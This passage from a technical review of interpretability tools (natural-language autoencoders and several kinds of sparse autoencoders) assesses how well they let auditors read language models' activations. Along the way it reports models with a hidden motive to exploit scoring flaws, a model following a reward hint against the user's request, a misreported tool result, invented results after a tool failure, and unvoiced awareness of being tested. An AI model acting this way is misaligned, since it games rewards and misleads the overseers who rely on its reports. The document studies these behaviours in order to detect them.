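They also trust themes more than details. When they checked claims against source texts, the descriptions usually got the topic right but the details wrong. For example, a description of a text on Korean history named the *Joseon Wangjo Sillok*, a historical source that the text does not mention. Dingeto's probes suggest a cause. At single positions, they recovered specific facts with about 6% accuracy and the gist with about 18%, both corrected for chance. Many details are therefore missing from the activation, or at least hard to read there, and the verbaliser fills them in. Averaging activations over positions raised accuracy on the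 gist to as much as 50%, so the gist behaves like a repeated meaning.

A third habit is to give more weight to claims that recur. The researchers ran the NLA on the last ten tokens of each text and counted how often each claim made at the final token also appeared at the earlier ones. Recurring claims were more likely to be true. Recurrence is useful evidence, but it is weaker than independent confirmation because neighbouring activations share most of their context and the verbaliser can repeat a wrong guess. The test covered only claims about the text, so applying the rule to claims about the model's thoughts is an extrapolation.

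A meaning gathered from many tokens may appear at only one position, so recurrence at nearby tokens is a poor test of a claim. In the model with the hidden motive, mentions of the scoring flaws appeared most often at the token that opens the assistant's turn. An auditor who discarded every claim without a match nearby could lose the most important one. It would be better to treat an isolated claim as a reason for another test. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues did this when Opus 4.6 gave its own correct answer, 491, without mentioning that a rigged tool had returned 492. References to deception appeared at the misreported answer but not before it. The researchers concluded that the model had noticed the discrepancy rather than planned to deceive. They also traced its computation with another method, which showed that it relied on an answer it had worked out earlier.

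Describing every position in a 10,000-token transcript takes five million tokens of output at 500 tokens per description, and the researchers consider longer transcripts impractical. Bazzani and Mossing tried averaging activations over a window and describing the average. For the secret-word models, wider windows always made the word harder to find, since it appeared mainly at the start of the assistant's turn. But when Qwen3-8B invented a result after a tool failed, descriptions from anywhere in the invented passage were about equally likely to mention the invention, and wider windows helped until they extended beyond that passage.

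When the verbaliser received 12 neighbouring activations separately, its descriptions copied runs of 11.2 tokens from the text on average, compared with 2.8 for the ordinary NLA. A reconstructor given only the last 12 tokens of the text, with no description, explained 0.64 of the variance. Adding input positions can therefore raise the score through quotation instead of interpretation.

### Measuring unspoken evaluation awareness

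A model may suspect that it is being tested without saying so, and behave better as a result. To measure this in Opus 4.6, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues picked 50 random tokens from the model's responses in each transcript, leaving out tool calls. They generated a description of the activations at each token, and a grading model judged whether it referred to a test or benchmark. They counted a transcript as showing awareness of testing if any of the 50 descriptions did. Two of the researchers graded 186 descriptions by hand and agreed with the grading model on 97%.

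The method flagged two (4%) of 50 transcripts from Anthropic's internal use of Claude Code, a coding assistant. Both were conversations about designing evaluations. The researchers treated roughly that rate as the noise level and found awareness above 5% on 10 of 16 evaluations. The model never voiced suspicion on seven of those ten.

Even with 97% agreement, the any-of-50 rule can produce many false positives, because each of the 50 descriptions is another chance for an error. If the grader wrongly flagged 3% of descriptions, and the errors were independent, the rule would flag $1 - 0.97^{50}$, or 78%, of transcripts from a model with no suspicion. The 4% rate on Claude Code implies an error rate of at most about 0.08% per description, or one in 1,200. A hand-graded set of 186 is far too small to establish such a low rate, so the deployment transcripts are the better check. But that sample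 is also small, and two out of 50 is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 0.5% to 14%.

The table compares the rule with a stricter one that requires three flagged descriptions. The shares in the second column are invented, and the calculation treats the 50 tokens as independent.

| Case | Share of tokens flagged | Any of 50 | At least 3 of 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grading errors only | 1% | 39% | 1% |
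| Awareness in one short passage | 0.5% | 22% | 0.2% |
| Awareness at scattered tokens throughout | 10% | 99% | 89% |

The any-of-50 rule is very sensitive to a signal that is faint at each token but present throughout. The stricter rule would keep most of that sensitivity and remove most isolated errors. Neither rule helps if the signal is too weak to appear in any single description, though averaging the activations before describing them might. A higher threshold also would not remove errors that come from a transcript's topic, as with the two conversations about designing evaluations.

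Short passages are harder to detect. In the blackmail test, the method found less awareness than the model expressed openly. The researchers attribute this to sampling 50 tokens from responses that were thousands of tokens long and contained only a short openly suspicious passage. Even descriptions at tokens next to that passage did not mention awareness. In addition to random tokens, an auditor could sample tokens at fixed places, such as the start of each turn and the ends of sentences.

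The researchers also tested whether measured awareness changes when it should. Rewriting the prompts of 11 evaluations to look more realistic lowered measured awareness or left it unchanged. That is only modest evidence, because a tool that merely described the prompt's format would give the same result. In another test, they left the prompts alone and added or subtracted a direction for evaluation awareness inside the model. Measured awareness rose or fell accordingly on all six evaluations. This shows that the NLA can detect that direction, but it doesn't show how strongly an unmodified model believes it is being tested. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues call the any-of-50 rule arbitrary and recommend using the measure only to compare conditions.

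### Changing a rabbit to a mouse

Reconstruction shows that a description helps to identify an activation. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) treats faithfulness as a separate question, which is whether the activation contributes to the output in the way described. An intervention can test this directly.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave Opus 4.6 the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it" and asked for a rhyming second line. At the line break, before the model had written any of that line, the description mentioned a rabbit. They edited the description, changing "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese". The reconstructor turned both versions into activations, and the difference between them, $\Delta$, gave a direction to add at the line break:

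$$h \rightarrow h + \alpha\,\lVert h\rVert\,\frac{\Delta}{\lVert\Delta\rVert}.$$

With a large enough $\alpha$, the model stopped ending the line with "rabbit" and most often used "mouse" or "house". One version read "His hunger was like a ferocious mouse". But the edit succeeded only about half the time, and some of the lines were odd, such as "that of a mouse in a house of a cat".

Since the edited description contains the word "mouse", the direction might make that word more likely, whatever the model was planning. A second edit avoids this problem. Given a system prompt revealing that even numbers would earn a reward, Opus 4.6 gave even numbers although the user had asked for an odd one. The researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the description of a token in that prompt and added the resulting direction at that token. The model then gave odd numbers more often than when they added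 a random direction. Neither "reward" nor "penalty" names the answer, so this is better evidence that the description captured something the model uses.

The researchers suggest three reasons why the rhyme edit often failed: the plan may matter most at another layer, the reconstruction may be inaccurate, or the plan may be spread across tokens. The layer probably matters, because replacing the whole activation at the line break did not change the rhyme in Opus 4.6 but consistently did in Claude Haiku 3.5, where the NLA read a layer that earlier work had linked to planning. To test whether the plan is spread across tokens, an auditor could make the edit at the line break and at several tokens of the first line together, and compare it with random changes of the same size at the same tokens. If the joint edit works much more often than the edit at the line break alone, the description of that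 one activation probably showed only part of the plan.

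## Why dictionaries trained on single tokens favour local features

An SAE can find concepts that an auditor did not think to look for, because it learns its dictionary from activations alone. In practice, many of the features it finds are about wording. In *Temporal Sparse Autoencoders*, Bhalla, Oesterling and colleagues (2025) quote the description of one feature from a public dictionary for Gemma 2-2B: "the phrase 'The' at the start of sentences". They think it is more likely that the way researchers train SAEs favours surface patterns than that the model itself represents little else, and the training objective supports their view.

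### What the objective rewards

A standard SAE minimises

$$\mathcal{L} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\Big(\lVert h_t - D a_t\rVert^2 + \lambda R(a_t)\Big).$$

Here $h_t$ is the activation at position $t$, the columns of $D$ are the feature directions, and $a_t$ holds the features' weights at that position. The first term is the reconstruction error. The penalty $R$, usually the sum of the weights, pushes most of them to zero, and $\lambda$ sets the penalty's strength. Many newer SAEs drop the penalty and instead keep only the $k$ largest weights, either at each position or on average over a batch. Typical values of $k$ are 20 and 128, for dictionaries of about 16,000 to 65,000 features.

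The SAE's error and its limit on active features apply to each token separately, so a feature that stays active through a whole passage takes up a slot at every token. Suppose each activation in a 100-token passage has a part for the current word, with squared length 9, and a part at right angles to it for the passage's topic, with squared length 1. If only one feature can be active per token, a word feature reduces the squared error from 10 to 1, while the topic feature reduces it only to 9. The SAE therefore uses a word feature at all 100 tokens and never represents the topic. If one slot covered the whole passage, the topic feature would reduce the total error by 100, compared with 9 for a word that occurs once.

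Real budgets are larger, so the topic may be encoded at some positions, but it competes there with much short-lived detail. Der and colleagues point out that much of an activation has to encode where the token is in the text and what comes next, and both change with every token.

The uneven frequency of token sequences adds to the effect. Dooms and Wilhelm (2025), in *Tokenized SAEs*, show that some short sequences are more than a million times as common in web text as an arbitrary sequence of the same length. Reconstructing the common ones well therefore lowers the average error most. Doing so is also fairly easy, because the last three tokens are generally enough to approximate an activation in GPT-2 small, even in deeper layers. Dooms and Wilhelm estimate that 35% to 45% of the features in one public SAE for this model reconstruct common single tokens, and that almost 70% reconstruct common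 pairs.

Dooms and Wilhelm then added a lookup table with one learned vector per vocabulary entry, so that the SAE's features no longer had to represent the current token. The reconstruction became $D a_t$ plus the vector for that token. The new SAEs matched the old reconstruction quality with about 25% fewer active features, and fewer than 5% of their features responded to any single token presented alone. When the researchers scored features by hand from 1 (single tokens) to 5 (deep meaning), the average rose from 1.7 to 3.0 for one type of SAE. They scored only 20 features per SAE, and GPT-2 small is a very small model by current standards. But the model stayed the same throughout, so the change in features must come from how the SAE was trained.

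### Independence between positions

Lubana, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *Priors in Time*, describe the same problem as a hidden assumption about language. They read the objective as the negative logarithm of a probability. The error term then measures how well the features account for the activations, and the penalty expresses a prior, meaning what the SAE assumes about the features before it receives any data. Because the penalty is a sum over positions, the prior is a product:

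$$P(a_1,\dots,a_T) \propto \exp\Big(-\lambda\sum_t R(a_t)\Big) = \prod_t \exp\big(-\lambda R(a_t)\big).$$

Because this prior is a product of one factor per token, it treats features at different tokens as independent. A "medicine" feature active at one token makes the same feature no more likely to be active at the next. The factor is also the same at every position, so the expected number of active features is the same at token 5 as at token 500.

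*The Independence Prior of SAEs Fragments Visual Concepts* (Mencattini, Nikolaou and colleagues, 2026) makes this more concrete by proving that shuffling the positions, while keeping each activation with its own features, leaves the objective unchanged. The paper studies image models, but the proof requires only a loss that adds up over positions, so it also applies to text. The SAE's loss on a coherent paragraph's activations is the same as its loss on those activations in random order.

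Lubana and colleagues compared these assumptions with activations from Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma 2-2B on general text. The intrinsic dimension, a rough count of the independent ways in which activations vary, rose steadily with position, whereas it stayed almost flat in an artificial signal with constant statistics. The correlation between activations a fixed distance apart also depended on where in the text they were. In the 2026 version of *Priors in Time*, the activations at the preceding 500 positions accounted for up to 80% of the variance at a given position. By comparison, 500 random directions would account for only about 12% in Llama's 4,096 dimensions and 22% in Gemma's 2,304.

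So the assumptions are clearly false, but how much harm they do is less clear, because data can outweigh a prior. If the direction for a topic is strong in 100 successive activations, using its feature lowers the error at each of them, and the SAE will use it 100 times. But if a repeated meaning has only a weak signal, the SAE can leave it out of the limited set of active features at every position, and the objective doesn't reward capturing a signal because it persists.

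A tight limit on how many features an SAE can use at once can also make features flicker. Lubana and colleagues prove that if activations vary locally in at least as many directions as this limit, an SAE with low error must assign different sets of features to some nearly identical activations. Since the number of directions rises along a text, the risk should grow in long documents. *Interpreting Video Representations with Spatio-Temporal Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) measured such flicker in video, where the average correlation between a model's representations of successive frames fell from 0.435 to 0.277 after SAE encoding. An auditor who reads an SAE at one position could therefore miss a concept that the SAE shows one token earlier.

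### Splitting off what the past predicts

Lubana and colleagues propose to divide each activation into a part that earlier activations predict and a part that is new:

$$h_t \approx D a_t^{\text{pred}} + D a_t^{\text{new}}.$$

An attention layer computes $a_t^{\text{pred}}$ by comparing the current activation with earlier ones and mixing information from those that match. An ordinary SAE encoder then handles the remainder. Only this new part has a sparsity limit, so a topic that has already lasted for a page no longer counts towards the limit. The first version calls this method Temporal Feature Analysis, and the 2026 version renames it "Temporal SAE". This report uses the older name to avoid confusion with the method of Bhalla and colleagues.

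On web text, the method rebuilt Gemma 2-2B's activations as accurately as the best standard SAE. To find out what each part captures, the researchers split the activations along a text into slowly and quickly changing halves with equal energy. They then compared the pattern of similarities between tokens in each half with that in each set of features. A score of 1 means the patterns match.

| Features | Slow half | Fast half |
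|---|---|---|
| Standard SAEs (three types) | 0.35–0.37 | 0.54 |
| Predictable part | 0.75 | 0.18 |
| New part | 0.19 | 0.75 |

Standard SAEs resemble the fast part more closely, as the argument predicts. But 0.35 is well above zero, so the researchers go too far in concluding that standard SAEs resemble only the fast part. The 0.75 for the predictable part is less impressive than it looks, because mixing earlier activations necessarily smooths them.

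Another test used 50 sentences such as "The old man the boat", where readers first take "man" for a noun, and 50 unambiguous ones such as "The sailors man the boat". The similarity between subject and verb in the predictable part was almost the same in both sets (0.47 and 0.44). For one standard SAE, it was 0.05 in one set and 0.44 in the other. Lubana and colleagues say their method recovers the correct reading. But the activation at "man" can't reflect "the boat", which comes later, so at most the method keeps both readings available until later words show which is correct.

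The main drawback for an auditor is that the predictable part is dense. Many of its features are active at once, so it does not give a short, readable list of the slow meanings. The attention module also adds about a billion parameters, according to *Persistent Sparse Autoencoders* (Luo, Espinosa Zarlenga and Jamnik, 2026). In that paper's comparison, it rebuilt activations less accurately than the much smaller alternative the paper proposes.

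### Temporal SAEs

Bhalla and colleagues keep the short list but change the training. They build on an old distinction in linguistics between what a text is about, which usually changes slowly, and its grammar and word choice, which change from token to token. A temporal SAE therefore reserves 20% of its roughly 16,000 features as high-level. These are trained to reconstruct the activation as well as they can on their own, and the remaining low-level features fill in what is missing.

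A contrastive loss then pulls the high-level features at neighbouring tokens together. Each training batch contains pairs of neighbouring tokens from $N$ different places. With $z_t^{(i)}$ as the high-level weights at the second token of pair $i$, and $s$ as cosine similarity, half of the loss is

$$-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log\frac{\exp s\big(z_t^{(i)}, z_{t-1}^{(i)}\big)}{\sum_{j=1}^{N}\exp s\big(z_t^{(i)}, z_{t-1}^{(j)}\big)}.$$

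The other half swaps the roles of the two tokens. The loss is low when a token's features are more similar to those of its neighbour than to those of tokens from other pairs. Without the comparison with other pairs, the SAE could achieve a low loss by keeping its high-level features constant. With two pairs, constant features make every similarity 1 and the loss $\log 2$, or 0.69. A similarity of 0.9 to the neighbour and 0.1 to the token from the other pair gives a loss of 0.37.

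The researchers trained Temporal SAEs on Pythia-160M and Gemma 2-2B and probed them with exam questions. They tested for meaning using the question's subject, for context using which question a token came from, and for syntax using the token's part of speech. Temporal SAEs clearly beat two standard types of SAE on meaning and context and lost little or nothing on syntax. In a passage spliced together from unrelated texts, their most active features changed where one text met the next, although some stayed active into the next text.

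The researchers also looked for features that separate replies people chose from those they rejected in a public Anthropic dataset about harmlessness. The temporal SAE returned an expected feature, "crime and malicious activities". It also returned "transition words and phrases", which led the researchers to notice a flaw in the data. Rejected replies were longer, averaging 49 tokens compared with 38 for chosen ones. A standard SAE returned features such as "specific bicycle components". These are selected examples, but finding an unexpected pattern in a large set of texts is close to what an auditor needs to do.

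The claim that high-level features change more smoothly has not held in every case. The smoothness score measures each active feature's largest jump between neighbouring tokens relative to the change in the activation, so a lower score means a smoother feature. Luo and colleagues trained temporal SAEs on the same two models at the same layers.

| Model | Study | High-level | Low-level |
|---|---|---|---|
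| Pythia-160M | Bhalla and colleagues | 0.09 | 0.17 |
| Pythia-160M | Luo and colleagues | 0.18 | 0.11 |
| Gemma 2-2B | Bhalla and colleagues | 0.10 | 0.15 |
| Gemma 2-2B | Luo and colleagues | 0.10 | 0.15 |

The scores agree exactly on Gemma, while their order is reversed on Pythia. Luo and colleagues also found no clear difference between the two groups in how long the signal along a feature's direction lasts. Labelling a feature high-level before training evidently does not guarantee that it becomes slow.

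Bhalla and colleagues report almost no loss in reconstruction, with 94% of the variance explained on Pythia-160M against 95% for standard SAEs. That comparison may show very little. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports that a single direction can account for about 90% of the variance in Pythia-160M, so an SAE could score well there while reconstructing everything else badly. The Gemma figures (75% against 75% and 76%) are more reassuring.

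### How many features are abstract

SAEs trained on single tokens still contain abstract features. Each token's activations reflect earlier text, so a feature can respond to a concept in several wordings, as Gurnee and colleagues' feature for numeric limits does.

Luo and colleagues give broader evidence from standard SAEs. They measured how strongly activations still pointed along a feature's direction in the tokens after the feature fired. This signal faded more slowly in real documents than in texts spliced together from unrelated sentences. So some of these directions carry information about the document as a whole, even though the SAEs were not trained to capture it.

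The dispute is therefore about how many features are abstract and how far an auditor can rely on them. Estimates vary widely with the definition. In *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?*, Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026) found 364 features in GPT-2 small that respond to one whole word and its variants, 91% of them in the lowest layer. They report this as 1.48%, but they divide a count from all twelve layers by the size of one layer's dictionary. The share of all 294,912 features is 0.12%, and even their loosest definition gives only 2.4%.

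That can be consistent with the 35% to 45% that Dooms and Wilhelm found in the same family of SAEs, because a feature can help rebuild "bank" whenever the word occurs and still respond to "loan" and "deposit". Dooms and Wilhelm would count such a feature, but Cho and colleagues would not. Strict word detectors are rare outside the lowest layer, but features tied more loosely to local wording are common.

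The share of clearly abstract features is more useful to an auditor. In *Beyond Token Scale*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) drew 1,000 features at random from a token-level SAE for Qwen3.5-9B. A feature passed if at least six of ten texts that strongly activated it shared a stable concept, and if no surface rule, such as a fixed phrase, explained the pattern. Of these features, 17.2% passed, compared with 34.8% for an SAE trained on averages over passages. Token-level training therefore makes abstract features scarcer, but at 17.2%, a dictionary of 65,536 features would still contain about 11,000 of them.

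A feature can have an abstract description and still depend on a few words. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* (2026) found that, depending on the model and data, 30% to 78% of the features most associated with reasoning got over half their activation from 30 vocabulary entries. Even a dictionary with 11,000 abstract features may lack the one an auditor needs. The model may still represent "misleading summary" even if the dictionary has no feature for it.

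### When a concept appears at scattered positions

Temporal SAEs are based on the assumption that an abstract feature should be active at neighbouring tokens. Der and colleagues object that conceptual features in ordinary SAEs commonly fire at scattered positions. If so, a loss that rewards smoothness across tokens encourages the wrong property.

The objection is strongest for gathered meanings. A faithful feature for the figurative meaning of "kick the bucket" should jump from zero to a high value at "bucket", but the contrastive loss discourages such jumps. The loss compares the high-level features as a group, so one of them can still jump if the others stay steady, and it doesn't apply to the low-level features. An auditor using a temporal SAE should therefore search both groups, since a low-level feature may well represent a sudden but important meaning.

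Variations tested by Bhalla and colleagues suggest that the paired tokens need not be neighbours. When they paired each token with a random one from up to 25 tokens earlier, accuracy on subject hardly changed (down 0.02), accuracy on context rose by 0.11, and accuracy on syntax fell by 0.10. The benefit seems to come from taking both tokens from the same text. This partly answers the objection, but the loss still favours features present at both tokens.

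Whether a preference for smoothness helps depends on whether the concept is smooth. Mencattini and colleagues built a similar preference into SAEs for images, and it recovered the true concepts better in 288 of 300 settings with artificial data. But they generated that data with smooth regions, so the assumption was true from the start. The tests of temporal SAEs have a milder form of the same weakness, because the subject of an exam question stays constant by design. By contrast, an intention to mislead might affect only the few tokens that determine what the model leaves out.

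Luo and colleagues avoid choosing in advance. Their persistent SAE gives each feature $k$ a running average,

$$m_{t,k} = \rho_k\, m_{t-1,k} + (1-\rho_k)\, a_{t,k},$$

and rebuilds the activation from these averages. Training sets $\rho_k$ between 0 and 0.999 for each feature. At 0.5 the average loses half its value in one token, and at 0.99 in about 69. Most features turned out fast and a small minority slow. A probe on the slowest features identified the current subject nearly as well as one on features that the researchers had picked using the subject labels.

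The slower features received new input more often than expected at punctuation and conjunctions, and the faster ones at nouns. This fits the objection of Der and colleagues, since a lasting topic may register only at scattered tokens, and the evidence that some models store summaries at full stops. A running average can connect these tokens even if the feature does not fire between them.

But a running average can also stay high after the model has stopped representing what the feature measures. Luo and colleagues replayed transcripts of failed prompt injections through Gemma 2-2B and trained a probe at the end of the untrusted text. Up to 350 tokens later, the slow features still gave a clearer sign of the injection than standard SAEs, whose accuracy fell towards chance. With $\rho_k$ at its maximum of 0.999, however, 70% of an average survives 350 tokens even if the feature never fires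 again, so the signal may exist only in the SAE's running average. Adding the slow features' directions to the model's activation did shift its answer about whether an injection had occurred, which shows that the model responds to those directions but not that it still held the information. To check, an auditor can measure how strongly the later activation points along the feature's direction. If that has returned to its usual level, the model may no longer represent the information there, even though the running average is still high.

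## Training dictionaries on passages and turns

Researchers have trained SAEs on units longer than a token, so that lasting meanings don't compete with wording at every token. The unit can be a conversation turn, a chunk of fixed length or a step in a chain of reasoning. Researchers also have to choose what the features should reconstruct: the unit's own average activation, the average activation of a neighbouring passage, or the text of the unit given everything before it.

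### Averaging a conversation turn

Der and colleagues replace the activations $h_1,\dots,h_n$ of a turn with their mean $\bar h$ and train an ordinary SAE on it. With $f(x)$ as the SAE's output for an input $x$, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{turn}} = \lVert \bar h - f(\bar h)\rVert^2, \qquad \bar h = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n} h_t.$$

The mean has as many entries as a single activation, so the architecture and training code stay the same.

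Averaging activations over a passage shrinks the parts that vary from token to token relative to the parts that stay the same. In the earlier example of a 100-token passage, each activation had a part for the current word, with squared length 9, and a part for the topic, with squared length 1. If all 100 words are different and their parts are at right angles to each other, the word parts average to a vector with a squared length of only 0.09. The topic part is the same at every token, so its squared length stays 1, and an SAE with room for one feature would now represent the topic. Der and colleagues compare the mean to a low-pass filter, which keeps the slowly changing part of a signal. But a word that fills 30 of the 100 positions still has a squared length of 0.81 in the average, almost as much as the topic.

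The researchers used layer 19 of Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct, about 70% of the way through the model, and LMSYS-Chat-1M, a large collection of real conversations with chatbots. The dictionary has 32,768 features, with an average of 128 active per turn. One pass over the data covers about 1.6 million turns and takes an hour and a half on four Nvidia H100 chips. For comparison, they trained a token-level SAE of the same size on the 266 million tokens in those turns.

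They also built a nested SAE, which puts both kinds of feature in one dictionary. All its features together rebuild each token's activation, while the first half alone has to rebuild the turn's mean:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{nested}} = \sum_t \lVert h_t - f(h_t)\rVert^2 + \alpha\,\lVert \bar h - f_{\text{half}}(\bar h)\rVert^2.$$

Here $f_{\text{half}}$ uses only the first half of the dictionary, and $\alpha$ is 1. A simpler design trains one SAE on the mean and a separate one on each activation minus the mean. This decoupled design reconstructs activations less accurately. It also prevents researchers from tracing effects between the two sets of features, because subtracting the mean removes any change that affects all tokens equally.

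The table gives each SAE's squared error as a share of the activations' squared length. An SAE that always returned zero would score 1.

| SAE | Error on turn averages | Error on single tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Turn-averaged | 0.097 | 1.799 |
| Token-level | 0.355 | 0.162 |
| Nested | 0.116 | 0.167 |
| Decoupled | 0.128 | 0.212 |

An auditor therefore can't get good results by feeding averages into an existing token-level SAE. Applying a turn-averaged SAE to single tokens, to find where in a turn a feature comes from, works even worse. The training data should also include both sides of the conversation. At layer 21, an SAE trained only on the assistant's turns had an error of 0.088 on those turns and 0.272 on the user's. Training on both lowered the error on the user's turns to 0.101.

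### A wrong answer that the token features missed

In one held-out conversation, the assistant had to name the highest number below 100 that does not contain the digit 9. It answered 95, but the correct answer is 88. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026), a collection of informal research notes, uses this case to explain why turn-averaging appeals to auditors, who find many token-level features "boring". The token-level list for this reply had features for digits and arithmetic but none for the error. The turn-averaged list included "Incorrect answers to digit-exclusion number puzzles" and "Confidently stating incorrect mathematical and numerical facts". The nested SAE also had a feature for wrong answers to such puzzles.

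The first of these features may detect the puzzle more than the mistake. Both training-style examples that Der and colleagues print for it are wrong answers to puzzles about avoiding a digit. If chatbots in the dataset usually fail these puzzles, a feature that detects the puzzle would get the same description. Changing 95 to 88 and checking whether the feature switches off would help settle this.

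The researchers found the example by browsing, so they also compared the SAEs on 2,000 held-out turns. To get one list per turn from the token-level SAE, they ranked its features by their sum over all tokens or by their highest value at any token. In the first test, Claude Sonnet 4.6 read a feature list and had to pick the matching text from ten options. In the second, it read a structured summary of the turn and two feature lists, then chose the list that described the turn more completely.

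| Features | Correct text picked out of ten | Average win rate for completeness |
|---|---|---|
| Turn-averaged | 73.9% | 87.9% |
| Token-level, highest value | 95.0% | 67.0% |
| Token-level, sum | 87.0% | 60.2% |
| Nested, sum | 70.6% | 31.5% |
| Nested, highest value | 57.3% | 3.4% |

Rare words and phrases make a text easy to recognise, and averaging removes most of them. The turn-averaged features better capture the kind of text. The second test somewhat favours these features, because the summary has 24 fields for general properties such as tone, persona and intent, and Sonnet was told not to quote or paraphrase the text when filling them in.

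The 87.9% also overstates the advantage, because it averages over four rival lists, one of which rarely won. Against the token-level list ranked by highest value, turn-averaged features won 79.7% of the time. The win rate also depends on the judge. In a separate check, it averaged 62.7% with Claude Haiku 4.5 as the judge and 49.1% when the researchers started Sonnet's answer for it, which they take as a sign that Sonnet judges unreliably in that format. Comparing descriptions by embedding similarity, without a judge, also put turn-averaged features first, but only narrowly (0.663 against 0.647 for the token-level sum). Turn-averaged features probably do give a fuller description, but how much fuller is uncertain.

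Auditors often start with a suspected trait instead of a transcript. Der and colleagues had the model answer questions under prompts that encouraged or discouraged a trait, then ranked features by how much more active they were in the encouraged replies. For flattery, the turn-averaged list included "Compliments, flattery, and praise directed at individuals". For making up facts, the top entry was "Assistant declining to make predictions about uncertain future events", which sounds like the opposite. That list also included "Chemistry responses with confident factual errors and incorrect formulas". The token-level lists also mixed relevant and puzzling features, and the researchers did not measure which SAE did better.

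### Smaller attribution graphs

An attribution graph shows which features contributed to an output and by what route. Its nodes are the active features at several layers, and its edges estimate how strongly one feature affects another. With token-level features, every token adds its own set of nodes. A ten-turn conversation of 250 tokens, with 128 active features per token at each of four layers, therefore produces $250 \times 4 \times 128 = 128{,}000$ nodes. With turn-averaged features, each turn adds only one set, so the graph has $10 \times 4 \times 128 = 5{,}120$ nodes, regardless of how long the turns are.

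The edge from feature $A$ in one turn to feature $B$ in the same or a later turn has the weight

$$W_{A\to B} = a_A \cdot \frac{1}{n_A}\sum_{t} d_A \cdot g_t,$$

where $a_A$ is how active $A$ is, $d_A$ is its direction and $n_A$ is the number of tokens in its turn. The gradient $g_t$ measures how much a small change in the activation at token $t$ would change the average input to $B$.

Der and colleagues built such a graph for a 14-turn conversation in which the model refused requests, then complied, and finally produced repetitive nonsense. The full graph had 7,239 nodes and 10.4 million edges. Automatic pruning reduced it to about 1,300 nodes and 110,000 edges. The researchers then traced the strongest connections back from the nonsense by hand. The chain led from a feature for repetitive text to one for jailbreak prompts, which try to get a model to ignore its safety rules, and from there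 to features for nuclear weapons and safety disclaimers in earlier turns. When they repeated the trace with token-level features, the chain led to features for "chemical compound names" and "JSON".

The turn-level chain comes from one conversation, so it is weak evidence about what caused the nonsense, even though it makes a better story. To test the edge weights, the researchers added a feature's direction at every token of its turn and measured the change in the connected feature. They tested the 40 strongest edges between layers in each graph, over 300 conversations and all three types of SAE. The edges almost always had the right sign. Their sizes matched the measured effects less well for turn-averaged features than for token-level or nested ones, and the match got worse in longer conversations, where an auditor would most want a smaller graph. The turn-averaged features also accounted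 for the smallest share of the model's computation, and the nested ones for the largest.

Another test paired a system prompt containing 12 paragraphs of instructions with eight questions, each aimed at one paragraph. For example, "What is 347 multiplied by 28?" should increase the influence of the paragraph about showing the steps in maths problems. With turn-averaged features, that paragraph's share of the influence rose by 0.8 percentage points from 6.2%. With token-level features, it rose by 0.7 points. All eight questions increased the right paragraph's share with every SAE, by 0.3 to 1.9 points. Averaging makes the graph much easier to read, but none of these tests provides evidence that it makes the graph more accurate.

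### Rebuilding a chunk or predicting its neighbour

Reports and web pages don't have marked turns as chat transcripts do, so Wang and colleagues train on chunks of 32 to 512 tokens from general text. They take two neighbouring chunks, $A$ and $B$, from the same document and run the model on each one separately, so $A$ does not affect the activations for $B$.

Their Mean-Chunk SAE rebuilds the chunk's own mean, just as a turn-averaged SAE rebuilds a turn's. This still rewards the SAE for any wording that survives the averaging. Cross-Chunk instead has to predict the mean of the neighbouring chunk:

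$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{cross}} = \tfrac{1}{2}\Big(\lVert \bar h_B - f(\bar h_A)\rVert^2 + \lVert \bar h_A - f(\bar h_B)\rVert^2\Big).$$

A phrase that occurs only in $A$ is of little use for predicting $B$, but the subject they share is. Joint-Chunk does both tasks with one dictionary, using all the features to rebuild the chunk and half of them to predict its neighbour:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{joint}} = \frac{1}{1+\alpha}\left(\frac{\lVert \bar h_A - f(\bar h_A)\rVert^2}{b_{\text{self}}} + \alpha\,\frac{\lVert \bar h_B - f_{\text{half}}(\bar h_A)\rVert^2}{b_{\text{partner}}}\right).$$

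The constants $b_{\text{self}}$ and $b_{\text{partner}}$ are the errors from always guessing the average target, and they put the two tasks on the same scale. With $\alpha = 0.25$, rebuilding has a weight of 0.8 and prediction has a weight of 0.2. All three losses also have a small term that revives unused features.

The researchers trained these SAEs, along with a standard token-level SAE and a temporal SAE, on the same billion tokens, using activations from layer 21 of Qwen3.5-9B-Base. Each dictionary has 65,536 features, with 128 active on average. Neighbouring chunks had a lot in common. An ordinary neural network predicted 68% of the variance in a neighbouring chunk's mean activation, and Joint-Chunk reached 67% with a limited set of features. Some of the shared information is probably very general, such as whether the document is code or prose.

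Mean-Chunk, which uses averaging, is the SAE mentioned earlier that doubled the share of clearly abstract features, to 34.8%. The temporal SAE, which encourages neighbouring tokens to have similar features, did not raise the share in this comparison, reaching only 16.8%.

In a retrieval test, each SAE received one chunk and ranked 749 others, one of which came from the same document. The matching chunks shared few words, and all the candidates had the same length. Cross-Chunk ranked the right one in its top five 77.0% of the time, compared with 64.1% for the temporal SAE, the better of the two token-level SAEs. Random ranking would succeed less than 1% of the time. The documents were new, but the task resembles Cross-Chunk's training task, since both depend on what two chunks of a document have in common. Cross-Chunk also did best at sorting scientific papers by field, which is less similar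 to its training task, with 82.9% accuracy on papers from later years.

The largest difference came from a test of detecting kinds of reasoning. A token-level feature for backtracking may respond to the word "wait", which also occurs in "Please wait by the entrance". Wang and colleagues had a language model write 500 passages for each of five kinds of reasoning. For each kind, they used 400 passages to choose one feature per SAE and kept 100 for testing. They set each feature's cut-off so that it flagged at most 5% of unrelated documents. They also had the test passages rewritten to keep the change of plan but remove the telltale words. Mean-Chunk still detected backtracking in 66% of the rewritten passages. Both token-level SAEs detected it in under 5%, no better than their permitted rate of false alarms.

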